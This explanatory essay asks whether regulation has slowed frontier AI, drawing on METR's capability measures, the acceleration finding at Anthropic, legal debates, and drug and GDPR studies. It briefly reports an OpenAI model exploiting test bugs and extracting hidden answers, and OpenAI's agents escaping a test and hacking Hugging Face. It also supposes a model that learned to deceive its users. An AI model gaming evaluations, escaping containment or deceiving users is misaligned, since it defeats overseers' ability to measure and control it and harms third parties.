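# Has any regulation slowed frontier AI development? The evidence, and how to judge the claim that AI is ungoverned

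## Frontier AI, its pace, and the kinds of rules that could slow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Many people describe the field as unregulated, and many others say that regulation is holding it back. The second claim is about pace, meaning how fast the best available capability rises. The first often relies on pace too, because people infer from the models' quick improvement that nothing restrains them. To check either claim, it helps to know what a company does between buying its chips and selling a product, because a rule that stops one of those activities may not affect the others.

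### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier model, a developer needs chips, electricity to run them, data and staff. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a very large body of text, code and images through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. This can occupy a large data centre for months. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

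Much AI progress comes from the many smaller experiments that researchers run alongside big training runs to test ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data supplying the rest. It also estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is one part of the labour and experiments also need compute (the computing power for training and running models). These are one observer's rough guesses, and later evidence from inside Anthropic points to a larger effect. Even if these figures are off, a rule that halves one input would not necessarily halve the pace of progress, because a company can rely more on the others.

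AI companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it, either to everyone or to selected users. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, gives separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. Internal use has become part of making the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involve launching one. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

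A rule could slow development at any of these stages. Export controls limit who may buy the chips. Copyright and data protection law affect the training data, and planning permits affect the data centre and its power supply. A government could also regulate training and internal use directly, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a forecasting group, describes how. One proposal would make US companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let them use AI in their research only if the model had finished training about nine months earlier. At the release stage, the most obvious rule would require a test, which can be short. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access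 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for its pre-release tests.

### Development, release and availability

People use the word "slowdown" for three different things. The first is a delay in development, when a company builds its most capable model later than it otherwise would have. The second is a delay in release, when the model exists but customers have to wait for it. The third is a delay in a single country, where residents may wait years for a model that is on sale everywhere else, even though research continues on schedule.

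In 2026, Anthropic kept training new models while earlier ones remained unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company completed training runs for three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October. In early November all three were still unreleased. If a regulator had forbidden the release of Model 2 for three months from the end of July, customers would have gone without it for those months. But Model 3 and Model 4 could have finished training on the same dates, and Anthropic's staff could have kept using unreleased models in their research.

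A long enough hold on release would probably slow development eventually, because sales pay for chips and records of customers' use can serve as training data. At first, a hold might speed development up, since compute that customers aren't using is available for research. Other rules would slow development without delaying release. Under the nine-month proposal, AI Futures Project expects the public would get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for AI research.

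All this makes a model's release a poor point at which to monitor development. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the current standard of assessing one model when it is released to the public, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

### Measures of pace

The simplest measure of the pace of frontier AI is growth in training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. A company can estimate training compute before a run begins, which makes it convenient for anyone drafting a rule. But it leaves out how well the company uses those operations, as well as the compute spent on experiments and on running models. Capability can speed up while compute grows at its old rate, as appears to have happened at Anthropic. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has recently proposed another measure,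 the perplexity of its pretrained models, which is how badly they predict text. Perplexity reflects better algorithms, but only those that improve pretraining.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, so models from different years can be compared even after the older tests have become too easy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. A companion analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. In its best-fitting curve, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make a one-off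 jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The index is limited as evidence about regulation because it covers only what benchmarks cover, mostly tasks with checkable answers, and its public version includes only models that outsiders can test. Estimates of acceleration also depend on when the analyst assumes growth sped up. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, on a scale that is not directly comparable with Epoch's, and *Over eight months of progress in two* sets out the company's estimates from spring 2026. Growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the change is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, but to 67.4 if it is placed one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

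METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR expresses a model's capability as a length of task. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rate. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

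METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Less than a year later, the test was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Press accounts of METR's chart now cite a doubling time of four months, and at that rate the interval spans more than 14 months of progress. By May 2026, METR was warning that all readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or extracted hidden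 answers.

METR published a revised test on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while judgment lags behind coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

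*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error matters less here, because a slowdown would show in the doubling time. Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. OpenAI's internal data support part of this. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This puts the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work somewhere near two to four hours, well below Cotra's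 figure for an older model on METR's tasks. Even so, the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

The last common measure is the gap between leading developers, measured as the number of months a rival takes to match the leader's score. It is useful when a rule binds only one company or country. It can't detect a slowdown that affects all developers equally, and the gap can narrow just because the follower copies the leader.

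### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of the public measures cover what a company has built but not released. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this list at length.

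METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the figures differed because METR counted newer models that the company had not yet released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

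Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The remaining evidence is consistent with a smaller speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, that such runs tend to bring a one-off jump, and that after allowing for this jump the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that survived redaction. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, so it may have been partly catching up. Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at around 12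 times, but METR treated that figure as very weak evidence. Some speed-up still seems hard to deny. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the conclusions but added that the exact amount is hard to state.

METR's findings on bottlenecks are the most relevant to the dispute over regulation. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its view several times. A rule on chips or copyright would slow a developer mainly by tightening one of these limits, so no such rule was visibly stopping Anthropic in October 2026. We can infer little from this about a Chinese developer short of chips, or about whether Anthropic would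 have moved even faster without any rules.

### Regulation and governance

Regulation here means binding rules that a public authority makes or applies, with a penalty for breaking them. Governance covers everything that steers a company's conduct, including regulation, courts, pressure from officials, technical standards and the company's own policies.

The Anthropic case shows the difference between governance and regulation. The company set itself a line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early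 warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its line, as Rodriguez reports. It is wrong to call this "ungoverned", because there was a threshold, an outside reviewer and a public admission. But Anthropic chose the threshold, invited the reviewer and edited the review, so anyone who calls it "regulated" needs to identify a law that made the company do these things.

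Five kinds of instrument might have affected the pace of frontier AI.

| Instrument | Is it regulation? | Cost of ignoring it | Stages it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law (copyright, data protection, planning) | Yes | Fines, damages, court orders, refusal of a permit | Data, power, release |
| AI-specific law | Yes | Fines or orders under the statute | Training, internal use or release, depending on the text |
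| Export control | Yes | Civil and criminal penalties | Chips, foreign staff, access from abroad |
| Informal government request | No, unless a legal power stands behind it | Lost contracts or goodwill, threat of formal action | Mostly release |
| Voluntary commitment | No | Damage to reputation | Any stage the company chooses |

Measures in the lower rows can move into the upper ones. A legislature can require companies to keep the safety promises they publish, and a request from an official who could readily issue a formal order is voluntary only in name. In such cases, it helps to establish what would have happened to the company if it had refused.

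## What people mean when they say AI is unregulated

People who call AI unregulated often compare it with food. In September 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked an audience at CogX, a technology festival in London, whether they would board an untested plane, then told them that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, 2023). Russell wanted governments to ban certain behaviours outright, such as a system copying itself or breaking into someone else's computer. Any system that did so would come off the market, and its developer would be fined 10% of annual revenue. He said that the US and the UK had no such red lines but that China already had rules for tools like ChatGPT, so his complaint was about particular countries and a particular kind of rule.

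Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work led to today's AI, used the sandwich comparison in a TED talk in April 2025, according to the summary in TwinMind's *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. He talked about the speed of AI development as much as about law. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) recalls a letter in which he and some 30,000 others asked AI companies to wait six months before building their next models, but no company paused.

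Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. MIT News quotes him telling CNBC that AI is the only industry that is "completely unregulated". In a 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, he said only that the US had more rules on sandwiches than on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

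Tegmark gave his fullest version of the comparison in July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its experimental agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he imagines owning a sandwich shop where a health inspector finds 18 rats and forbids him to sell anything. When he offers to release superintelligent robots that he can't control instead, the inspector has to admit that this is legal. Tegmark wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as he says restaurants, drug companies and carmakers must. By October, an industry executive, Brad Smith, had made a similar comparison, which Dent (2026) reports in *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*.

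### Four readings of the claim

"AI is unregulated" literally means that no law applies to AI companies, but most people who say it seem to mean something narrower. They may mean that no law is specific to frontier models, that companies do not need approval to train or release a model, or that existing rules do not reduce the risk enough. Each claim would take different evidence to refute, and none of the usual replies answers them all.

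| Reading | What would refute it | Reply: general law applies | Reply: many places have AI laws | Reply: rules on uses already burden developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law applies to AI companies | One law that a court or agency can enforce against them | Refutes it | Refutes it | Refutes it wherever such a rule is in force |
| No law is specific to frontier models | A statute with duties for their developers | No bearing | Refutes it for California and the EU | No bearing |
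| No authority must approve a model before training or release | A legal duty to get permission first | No bearing | Refutes it for public release in China | No bearing |
| Existing rules do not reduce the risk enough | Evidence that the remaining risk is below an accepted limit | Weak for the largest harms | Unsettled | No bearing, since a cost is not a protection |

Lawyers tend to reply that ordinary law already covers AI. *Zooming In On AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026) lists consumer protection, civil rights, intellectual property, privacy and antitrust law among the rules that US courts and agencies apply to AI. In Shapira's debate, Ball points out that OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over physical harm from chatbots. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies warning of mass destruction are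 announcing products so dangerous that they would be illegal. She argues that the measures these companies request in response, including their own regulator and immunity from laws against collusion, would free them from laws that already bind them.

Tegmark's line to CNBC is therefore wrong if he meant it literally. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so general law is poor protection against the largest risks. Ball concedes that if someone made a pandemic with an OpenAI model, the damages might reach $100 trillion, and a successful lawsuit would bankrupt the company without compensating the victims. The threat of a lawsuit is also a limited deterrent, because a company that a $1 trillion judgment would ruin has no further financial reason to avoid a disaster a hundred times worse.

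Another reply is that many jurisdictions have now passed laws on AI itself. Russell was right about the US in 2023, but California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orzechowski and colleagues, it requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model could help cause a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The EU AI Act also sets duties for general-purpose models. The claim that no law is specific to frontier models can now apply only to US federal law. Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026) notes that there is no federal equivalent of the EU's act.

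SB 53 does not require a company to get permission to train or release a model. China comes closer to an approval system. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) describes Chinese rules, in place since 2023, that require a security assessment and a content review before a company offers a generative model to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. But these rules apply only to products for the public, so a Chinese company can train a model and use it internally before the assessment and review. No country appears to require approval for training. In the US, the government held up some model releases in 2026, so officials can hold up a release even without an approval law.

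Some critics answer that rules on how people use AI already burden developers, or soon will. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm. The businesses using AI would face the paperwork first, but developers would lose sales if it deterred those businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore think that rules on AI use can be more onerous than rules on models.

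That is a plausible prediction, but Texas legislators stopped considering HB 1709 in March 2025, so nobody has observed its effects. The prediction is also little evidence of whether frontier AI lacks approval rules or adequate protection, because a rule can cost developers a lot without addressing the main risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on how AI is used would do this in some cases. For instance, if a model learned during training to deceive people, its users would have little ability to detect it.

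### What would count as adequate governance

The claim that existing rules do not reduce the risk enough is the hardest to test, because there is no agreed standard of "regulatory adequacy". The main trackers of AI governance count laws, strategies and documents; one database at Georgetown University holds more than 950. Such counts don't measure whether companies behave differently or whether AI does less harm. In banking, by contrast, the Basel accords, a set of international agreements on bank supervision, turn the vague aim that banks should be safe into capital ratios that an auditor can check. Tegmark points to nuclear power, where, he says, a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

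A limit like that is useful only if people can estimate the risk, and for AI the estimates are very far apart. In Shapira's debate, Ball puts the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark puts the chance that humans lose control at over 90% if AI companies never face anything like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They aren't estimating quite the same event, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. The present statutes could therefore seem adequate for this risk to someone with Ball's estimate and reckless to someone with Tegmark's.

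Incidents offer firmer evidence, at least on narrower questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* considers whether the law would require a company to disclose something like the Hugging Face hack. It concludes that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events and that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits. Its two other examples of the risk of underreporting include a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Reporting alone doesn't make a model safer, but a regulator that never hears about accidents can't tell whether its rules prevent them. Gaps in reporting therefore count against the view that existing law is adequate.

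### The sandwich comparison as an argument

The claim that AI is less regulated than a sandwich is largely fair as a description of US law. A food inspector can enter a kitchen uninvited, compare it with a written standard and close it before anyone falls ill. No US agency has that combination of powers over a frontier AI company. METR's reviewers had access to Anthropic because the company allowed it, and Anthropic decided what they could publish. The EU AI Act comes closer to food inspection because it lets the European Commission examine a model and restrict its sale.

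The comparison is less convincing as an argument for new rules. It doesn't show whether AI is regulated too little or sandwiches too much, and Ball says in Shapira's debate that the US overregulates sandwiches. He also argues that AI models are general-purpose tools, like the computers that help a restaurant get its ham, and that the US regulates the restaurant rather than the computers. This is a good objection to inspecting every chatbot a restaurant might use, but a weaker one to regulating the companies that build frontier models, which have premises, staff and procedures just as a restaurant does. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend regulating those companies, and suggest spending of over $1 billion a year on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

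A more serious difference is that food inspectors have agreed hazards to look for, such as rats in a kitchen, while no comparable checklist exists for a frontier model. Ball points out that aircraft regulators check specifics, such as whether the turbines have the right chemistry, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone could write similarly specific requirements for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark would let the company choose its method but require it to persuade independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. Bengio, in *Why and how to regulate Frontier AI?*, accepts that the science cannot yet provide strong assurances. He wants rules that push companies to invest in safety research without prescribing particular tests.

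Tegmark also compares AI to drugs and cars, but the two are regulated differently. US drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, while US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so treating AI like cars would be much less strict than treating it like drugs. His best-known example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he says caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The real number was probably somewhat over 10,000 worldwide, and very few of these children were American, because the FDA had refused to approve the drug. That refusal makes the true history a better argument for approval before sale than Tegmark's version.

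His proposed check before release would have come too late for the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI was still running the agent internally when it hacked Hugging Face. The sandwich shop comparison suggests a better rule for this case, since a health inspector looks at the kitchen as well as the food. The equivalent for AI would be a right to inspect how a company uses its models before it releases them.

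The US Constitution may also treat AI differently from food. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* presents a case that AI output is speech, which would give it far stronger protection than the sale of food. One reader replies that safety testing and the use of training data are conduct, which the government can regulate even if the model's output is speech. Another doubts that the protection would extend to agents that act in the world. If these replies are right, the Constitution would mainly limit rules on what a chatbot may say, and most of the rules that Tegmark and Russell want would survive.

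### Weak rules and fast progress

"AI is ungoverned" and "nothing has slowed AI down" are different claims, and either could be true without the other. A rule can reduce harm without delaying any model. For example, when Ball worked in the White House, he helped with policies on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes it harder for someone to build a pathogen with an AI model's help, but it doesn't require the model's developer to do anything.

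A rule can also cause delay without making anyone much safer. ERNIE Bot waited six months under a regime that requires models to respect "core socialist values", and Abiri names no serious harm that the wait prevented. So a proven delay would not show that frontier models are governed well. Their rapid improvement also does not show that they are ungoverned, since SB 53 was in force for most of the year in which METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

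People also disagree about whether a rule should cause delay. Some AI safety advocates think the main purpose of regulation is to slow development, and would judge a rule by how much it reduces the growth of capabilities. They favour direct measures such as liability for harms, taxes on chips or a moratorium on new data centres. Tegmark's view is more selective. He wants to keep building AI tools that people can control, but would rather have safe superintelligence in 20 years than sprint to build it in three. In July 2026, over 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies called for international efforts to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. According to Democracy Now!, they wrote that society may need the option to buy time, which is a weaker request than calling for a slowdown now.

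Others think a rule has to justify any delay it causes. Ball thinks the US would lose a great deal by slowing itself down while other countries did not. He also fears that unions and established businesses would use a powerful regulator to block useful models that threaten jobs. Taylor reports that Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, warned at the festival where Russell spoke that too much regulation could leave Britain dependent on China. President Trump gave a similar reason in July 2026 for not wanting to restrict AI companies, adding that China has "virtually no controls". That is false, because China reviews models before their public release.

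Abiri calls the reasoning behind this position the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means putting off safety rules, winning the AI race, and dealing with the problems afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and coming first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

His evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy. A lead of a few months could also matter more now that AI is speeding up AI research,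 as METR found at Anthropic.

Abiri is less convincing when he argues that rules need not slow developers. He notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that gave it more money and fixed deadlines. Firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision also got authorisation 40% faster than usual. Both examples compare a good approval process with a worse one. A US frontier developer would be going from no approval process to having one, and neither example shows that this wouldn't slow it down. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules hold firms back, and cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. He mentions ERNIE Bot to show that China regulates AI, but it is also evidence that rules can slow developers, because a rule held the product back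 for half a year.

His argument can survive this weakness because it can hold even if regulation slows development. He expects unregulated development to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he expects rivals to acquire the same capabilities within months. If he is right about both, a country that gives up safety rules gains a short lead but creates a lasting danger, so some delay would be worth accepting. Giving up the rules would look much better if a lead of a few months turned out to be decisive, because even a short delay could then be a serious disadvantage.

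## How to tell whether a rule slowed development

A rule slowed frontier AI if some capability arrived later than it would have without the rule. If the capability appeared on date *T* and would otherwise have appeared on date *T*₀, the slowdown is *T* − *T*₀. Outsiders can often find out *T*, but nobody can observe *T*₀ because it is counterfactual, so every claim about a slowdown depends on an estimate of it.

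The estimate needs a specific capability, such as completing half of all software tasks that take a person 12 hours. For the frontier as a whole, *T* is the day the first developer anywhere reaches that capability, whether or not it releases the model. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) also counts moving people and money from riskier research to other work as slowing down. General progress could then continue at full speed, and only a measure of the riskier capability would show a change.

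A rule can slow development even when progress is fast, because its effect depends on how fast progress would have been without it. If Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up would have been 2.2-fold without some rule, that rule slowed the company down. A one-off delay is even harder to detect, because it shifts the whole curve later but leaves the subsequent doubling time unchanged. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a rule sets all developers back by six weeks, the best model's horizon on any given date would be about 21% shorter, say 9.4 hours instead of 12. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for a 12-hour model is far larger than that difference, so its chart could neither reveal nor rule out such a delay.

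It is just as easy to wrongly blame a rule for a delay that follows it. Technologies often advance slowly even without restrictions. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but, as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If a government had restricted research on mould in 1929, the next ten years would look like strong evidence that the restriction had slowed development.

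### Before and after: new medicines in the United States

Economists have argued about this problem in medicine for half a century. Before 1962, a US company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within a fixed period that the company had not shown the drug to be safe. That year Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over human trials. The number of new chemical entities (drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold before) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

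The simple comparison assumes that the old rate would have continued. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, replaced that assumption with a model. He supposed that companies want a stock of drugs suited to the market they expect, and that each year they close part of the gap between that stock and what they already have:

*n*ₜ = *a* + *bX*ₜ₋₂ + *cP*ₜ₋₂ − *kN*ₜ₋₁

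Here *n* is the number of new chemical entities in a year, *X* and *P* are the logarithms of prescriptions sold and of spending on doctors around two years earlier, and *N* is the number of entities introduced so far. Peltzman fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962, then used the later values of *X* and *P* to project about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual figure was about 16, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

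The model has one advantage over the simple comparison. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which might suggest a slump that would have continued anyway. Peltzman's equation accounts for nearly all of that fall and predicts a recovery. But he had only 15 annual observations, and his equation includes only demand, so the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 are counted as effects of the law.

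Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several rival explanations, including that companies had already made the easier discoveries and that better science had made safety testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies. They cite Stanley Lebergott's view that companies would have tested fewer venturesome drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

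Thalidomide is an especially hard rival explanation to rule out because it also helped the law pass. The same problem could easily arise with AI. If a serious accident led Congress to regulate frontier models, the accident would probably also make developers more careful, and a before-and-after comparison would count the accident's effect as part of the law's.

Another sign that a rule slowed an activity is that the activity speeds up once the rule is loosened. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 law that lowered barriers to making generic drugs. Many more manufacturers then entered the market, and prices fell. The paper also estimates that easier entry for generics discourages the invention of new drugs, so loosening a rule can speed up one activity while slowing another.

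### Comparing countries: the drug lag

Another way to estimate what would have happened without a rule is to look at a country that didn't adopt it. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the US. When both countries got a drug but at different times, Britain got it first about twice as often as the US did.

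This "drug lag" persisted from 1977 to 1987, when Britain was first with 114 drugs and the US with 41, according to *The drug lag* (1989). The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade of that period. But Britain had also required proof that drugs work since 1971, so the requirement alone can't explain the later lag. Differences in how the two regulators applied their rules, or in where companies chose to launch first, may have mattered more.

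The drug lag also measures a delay in availability, not in development. To study development, Grabowski and colleagues counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this figure fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If the US figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. In a more detailed analysis, they estimated that regulation made each new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, which is more than a third of the total rise in cost. Peltzman's method had attributed nothing to other causes.

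Britain was an imperfect control because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American requirements. Both facts would make Britain's decline steeper and the estimated effect of the US law too small. Grabowski and colleagues deliberately accepted this bias. The British figures also have a short baseline, with only two years before the US law. I still trust Grabowski and colleagues' range more than Peltzman's total, because it holds after accounting for the most obvious rival explanations.

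A control country is harder to find for frontier AI, because a few companies build almost all the leading models and sell them worldwide.

### Comparing firms: apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the law took effect. The number of apps leaving the store, which had averaged about 100,000 a quarter, rose to 600,000, and about a third of all apps disappeared.

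Few apps are clearly outside the GDPR, because it protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based. This makes it hard to measure the law's effect by comparing apps it covers with apps it doesn't. Janßen and colleagues compared developers by location. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, against 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. From these figures, we can't tell whether the law drove out apps worldwide or something else did.

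Janßen and colleagues think the law is the more likely explanation for the exits, partly because of which apps left. Among apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The departing apps had also received fewer updates, which suggests that their developers didn't think compliance was worthwhile.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022; full text also hosted by the University of Oxford, 2022) attributes the drop in apps to Google's purge of outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Both the purge and the GDPR would remove neglected apps that collect a lot of data, so the pattern of departures fits either explanation. The number of apps in Google's store began falling almost two months before the law took effect, with more than 116,000 disappearing in a single day, and Apple's store had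 no similar drop. However, the critique dates the purge partly by the drop that the purge is supposed to explain. Google's removal records could settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

The evidence that the GDPR deterred new apps is much stronger than the evidence that it removed a third of existing ones. Janßen and colleagues find that the number of new apps per quarter fell by about half on Apple's store too, which a purge by Google can't explain. The critique's figures for Apple count all the apps on sale, so the two findings are compatible. The GDPR probably did deter new apps, although a maturing market could account for part of the fall.

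Counting products can also exaggerate what users lost. The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage. The drop in new apps may have mattered more, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. The choice of measure matters even more for frontier AI, because a rule could halve the number of new models without delaying the best one.

### Company documents and modelling

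Statistical methods work best with many cases, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a few large training runs a year, so company documents are valuable evidence. The best would be an internal schedule written before anyone proposed the rule, which researchers could compare with what the company later did.

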